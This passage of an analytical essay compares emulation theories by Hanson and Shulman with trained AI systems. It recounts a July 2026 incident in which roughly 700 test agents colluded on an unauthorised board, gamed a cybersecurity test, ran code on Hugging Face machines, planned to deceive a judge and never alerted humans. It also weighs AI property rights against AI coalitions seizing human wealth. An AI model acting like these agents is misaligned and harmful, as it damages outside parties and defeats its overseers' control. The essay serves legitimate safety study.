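Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew on Hanson's ideas in a series of essays on why this century could be the most important in history. In one of them, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), he credits *The Age of Em* with inspiring much of the essay. He borrows its ideas of minds that run thousands or millions of times faster than ours, temporary copies that finish a task and then retire at slow speed, and teams that speed up or slow down so that each part of a project is ready on time. But he finds the book overly specific and doubts that a real world of digital people would look much like the one it describes.

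Karnofsky's essay is mainly about uploaded humans, and it discusses AI as the technology that might soon make them possible. One passage is closer to Shulman than to Hanson. Karnofsky imagines a government that programs a virtual society to return to an earlier state whenever somebody threatens to change who holds power, and he notes that the same mechanism could stop any dictator from taking over. Shulman had drawn the same two conclusions about resetting a police force, but Karnofsky doesn't seem to have taken them from him.

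In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky applied the idea of mass copying to trained AI systems. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He based this number on estimates of the computing power needed for training, not on Hanson's economics. He set aside whether or why the copies would attack anyone, which Shulman's work on loyalty tries to answer.

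In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes companies that copy their best engineers and managers, much as Hanson's firms copy whole teams. But Patel expects a firm's central AI to absorb what all its copies learn. Hanson and Shulman assumed that nobody could merge copies, and several of their conclusions depend on that assumption, including Hanson's doubt that short-lived workers would innovate.

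### Which concepts carry over

| Emulation models | Trained AI systems |
|---|---|
| Copy | Another instance running the same parameters |
| Spur | A session that somebody opens for one task and then closes |
| Saved state | The parameters, plus any stored record of a session |
| Value divergence | Different contexts, meaning the text each instance has read and written so far |
| Clan | All the instances of one model |

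Suppose a firm gives two instances of one model the work of the contract lawyer. One reads shipping contracts for a week, and the other deals with a client who lies to it. The second may treat the client's next message with suspicion, as the second lawyer would. But the week changes only the text the instance works from, not its parameters. When the firm closes the session, the suspicion disappears unless somebody saved the record. Divergence between instances is therefore easier to undo than divergence between emulations. It can still be large while it lasts, because the same parameters may produce very different behaviour in different contexts.

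The most important difference between emulations and trained models is where their aims come from. The lawyer wants a bigger flat because of the person she was before the scan, and Hanson's employers can only search for people whose wants suit them. A trained model has no earlier life and acquires whatever aims it has in training, and the company can train it again and replace every instance at once. Predictions that depend on human psychology, such as quarrels between copies over a husband or a clan's effort to dwell on shared childhood memories, give no reason to expect similar behavior from instances of a trained model.

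Training also provides a way to merge what separate copies learn, which emulations lack. A company can train the next version of a model on records of what thousands of instances did, so that all its successors learn a trick that one instance found. The company can also inspect the resulting model somewhat better than it could inspect an emulation. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for his podcast AXRP, Filan points out that engineers can log a model's training data and examine all its artificial neurons. He and Assadi agree that researchers understand artificial neurons better than they understand human brains.

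### Do instances recognise and favour each other?

A copy of the lawyer would recognise another copy within a minute, because they remember the same childhood. Instances of a trained AI system share no such private memories, and they seem to be bad at recognising their own work. *Know Thyself?* (Bai et al., 2025) tested whether ten language models could tell if they had written a given text, and which model had written it. Only four of the ten ever named themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely better than chance. The models tended to attribute texts to the GPT and Claude families, regardless of which model had written them.

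Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether AI models behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. They used a public goods game, in which each player decides how many points to put into a common pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally. If four players share a pool that the experimenter doubles, each point contributed returns half a point to every player, including the giver. Each player therefore does best by giving nothing, even though the group does best if everyone gives everything.

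Long and Teplica had four models play a repeated game, telling them in one condition that they were playing against other AI agents and in the other that they were playing against themselves. Being told they were playing themselves sometimes raised the models' contributions and sometimes lowered them. If the models had reasoned that a copy would choose whatever they chose, this information should always have raised contributions.

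Both experiments used short, artificial tasks, and neither shows how instances behave when they work for days on something they have been trained to pursue. The best evidence so far about that kind of work comes from an accident.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, which are instances equipped with tools and a task. Each agent was supposed to work alone. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another, and over the next five days about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

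Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the incident for six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

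They couldn't read so much text themselves, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to search and classify it. These agents made mistakes, and Sol was one of the models that took part in the attack, so the counts of messages are more reliable than the counts of motives.

Most of the agents on the board had a similar problem. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 22 percent made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Some tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for information about how the test was scored.

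### One model or several

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the attacking agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the remaining 5 percent or so ran Sol. The attack was therefore almost entirely the work of one clan, in the sense of instances of one model, but agents did not have to share a model to join.

The two models may have joined the attack at different rates. OpenAI's search for agents that had used the main board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. Sol agents made up 5 percent of the 700 attackers, or about 35. That would be 29 percent of the Sol agents in the search, while the other 665 attackers would be 62 percent of the research model's agents. These percentages are rough because they come from rounded numbers, and the two groups may have started at different times or had different amounts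 of time. The difference is consistent with some effect of sharing a model, but doesn't establish one.

The agents wrote little to suggest that they cooperated because they were copies. They wrote about helping "peers" and "the collective", and when they called each other exact duplicates they meant that they had the same task. But sharing a model may have helped them understand each other. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense, and suggest that this may be because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar problems.

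OpenAI attributes the cooperation to training. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, and it believes the habit of collaborating spread to situations without the tool. In some training runs, agents also found notes that others had left on shared systems and used them to exchange information. Training sometimes rewarded this, which made it more likely in later versions.

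This resembles Shulman's proposal to shape a saved state for loyalty and then copy it, except that nobody at OpenAI set out to produce this kind of loyalty. The loyalty is also more durable than the lawyer's identification with a sister, which weakens as their memories diverge. Every new instance starts with the trained habit at full strength.

### Why some agents did not join

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined it, making up at least 480 of the 700 attackers. Only about 220 of the other 670 or so agents took part, and timing probably accounts for much of the difference. Some agents had finished before the attack started on 11 July. A large fraction stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, apparently because something outside their control ended their sessions, and activity fell sharply afterwards.

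A few agents held back for ethical reasons. One concluded that another agent was uploading malicious data sets and decided to avoid the activity. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private data set to request access, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Many others wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on, sometimes on the grounds that their peers were doing it.

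Agents with the same parameters and the same problem therefore behaved very similarly, but not identically. The same model can also behave quite differently in another setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products.

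This seriously limits Shulman's method of testing some copies to learn about all of them, because a loyalty test applies to the other copies only in situations like the one tested. An operator who had tested the research model only under public-product conditions might have seen almost no sign of what it would do in July.

The incident also bears on Hanson's example of John Smith, who secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself and expects none of them to report him. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. We could reasonably conclude from the silence of 1,300 agents that fewer than one in 400 would report such an attack only if they had decided independently, but they were reading the same messages. Some also wrote that they saw no way to reach a person, whereas John's copies would know how to contact someone.

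### What the agents gave up for one another

Many agents risked their own tasks to help the others. An agent's session ended when it submitted its answer, so only agents still on the board could see what happened next. Some agents set up experiments that would report back after they had finished, even though a malfunction could make them fail their own tasks. Others tried things that might crash their own systems. In one case an agent urged another to attempt an experiment with little time left, and the volunteer agreed and posted nothing more. Within ten minutes, agents on the board were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

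This looks like the devotion Shulman described, but most of the volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that were near the end of their budgets or believed they had already spoiled their chance of a passing score. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, but agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects were already close to nothing and concluding, "Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and gave in when a recruiter asked it to honour its commitment. The agent that invented one of the experiments withdrew at the last moment because it decided the risk to its own task was too high.

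By Hamilton's rule, a modest concern for others would have been enough to justify helping, because the helper gave up almost nothing. These agents were more like Hanson's spurs, which will end anyway and are willing to help first, than like members of a superorganism who would give up a long future. The two agents that agreed reluctantly are the clearest cases of greater sacrifice, but both had believed their own scores were probably lost.

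Self-interest also explains most of the participation in the attack. Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 were interested in how the test was scored, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' work, and only 21 wanted to help peers or the group. These labels are rough, since Wijk and colleagues had little time to check them. But most agents that wanted information for themselves also passed on what they found, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

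### How well they coordinated

The agents had no manager at first, but some quickly became managers. One of them started on 9 July with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, much as a spur might leave notes for the lawyer. While it was active, the newcomer gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

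Hanson's objection that shared values do not produce coordination holds up fairly well here. The agents complained about duplicated effort. They invented rules for naming the owner of a shared file, asking others to hold off, and vetoing a proposal, but they didn't always follow them. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a request to wait.

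Having identical parameters also did not let an agent know who had written a message. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief, drawn from a paper about the test, that an automated judge would inspect how each of them had reached its answer. They organised much of their research around deceiving this judge, but OpenAI had not used one. An agent that doubted the judge's existence could have saved the others days of work. Hanson expected a family of copies to do badly at work that needs different ideas, and this is at least an example of a thousand similar agents remaining wrong together. They may have done so partly because newcomers learned the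 belief from the board, which could mislead a varied group as well.

Still, the group achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think no single agent of similar ability could have, even with far more time. It learned from experiments that ended the run of the agent conducting them, and a lone agent could not have used those results. But by 13 July the group had not found the general method of cheating it was looking for.

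### Would property deter a revolt?

The July agents owned nothing and had no legal standing, so they had nothing of their own to lose by stealing. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks AIs would be safer if they had something to lose. His essay *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026, proposes letting advanced AIs earn wages, hold property and make contracts. His argument has much in common with Hanson's 1994 case against revolt, and he refers readers to a later piece by Hanson.

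An AI with savings depends on the rules that protect them. If a coalition of AIs seized everything humans own, its members would fear being next, as Hanson described, and everybody would have less reason to work or invest. Assadi compares humans to Alaskans, who own property worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and Alaska couldn't stop them by force. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards. As an example of the damage, he told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated factories and farms.

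Filan objected that if humans no longer produce anything, AIs could take their property and leave every productive AI alone, without making any of them feel threatened. Assadi replied that AIs become obsolete too. Today's best system will one day be the least useful, living on its savings, and it would not want a rule that lets others take property from the unproductive. Filan pointed out that this argument requires AI progress to continue after humans have dropped out of the economy. It also assumes that old AIs can't upgrade themselves, and Assadi asked why, if they could, humans couldn't be upgraded too.

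Copies raise a harder problem, which Assadi himself states in general form. Property rights exist to let parties with different aims coordinate, so AIs that had no difficulty coordinating would not need to preserve them. He answers that even perfectly rational parties hide information from one another and can't always commit to keeping a promise. Neural networks are opaque, so an AI would prove little by showing another its parameters. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, much like Shulman's joint inspection teams, but one of them might plant a hidden flaw in it.

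These answers are good when the AIs are different models with different aims. They are much weaker for instances of one model, which may have the same aims and little reason to deceive each other. In an invented example, humans own 40 percent of all wealth and four equal blocs of AIs own 15 percent each. If the blocs seize the human share, each has 25 percent. If each then has a chance $p$ of being the next victim and losing everything, its expected share is $25(1-p)$ percent, which is less than its original 15 percent if $p$ is above 40 percent.

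The same calculation applies to two or more equal blocs. A bloc gains from seizing human wealth only if its chance of being the next target is lower than the human share of wealth. The deterrent would therefore grow stronger if that share shrank, as Hanson expects. But if all the AIs belong to a single bloc, no other bloc can turn on it, and it gains from seizure however little humans own.

The July agents did not act entirely as a bloc. They had separate tasks and scores, and within days they had invented owners, vetoes and signatures to avoid interfering with each other. A few traded favours. This is some evidence that instances of one model would need rules like property among themselves, contrary to the simplest version of the objection. But these rules protected only the agents on the board. They did not stop agents from using Hugging Face's machines and data, because Hugging Face had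 no part in the arrangement and could not punish anyone who broke it.

It also matters which entity would own the property. Assadi told Filan that it makes no sense to give rights to systems such as Claude Opus 4.5, and that the candidates are AIs whose desires persist from one context to another. An instance that exists for a week has no long-term savings to protect. If all the instances of a model owned their wealth together, they would be a clan in Hanson's sense and probably the kind of bloc that worries Assadi's critics. If each long-lived instance owned its own wealth, each would have reason to fear the others, but the company would first have to train them to want things for themselves.

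A company that wants its agents to share work freely has reason to train them the other way, as OpenAI did. Property would then deter a revolt mainly by setting one company's models against another's. Hanson expected about a thousand competing clans, but if a handful of models did most of the work, a few agreements between them might be enough to exclude humans.
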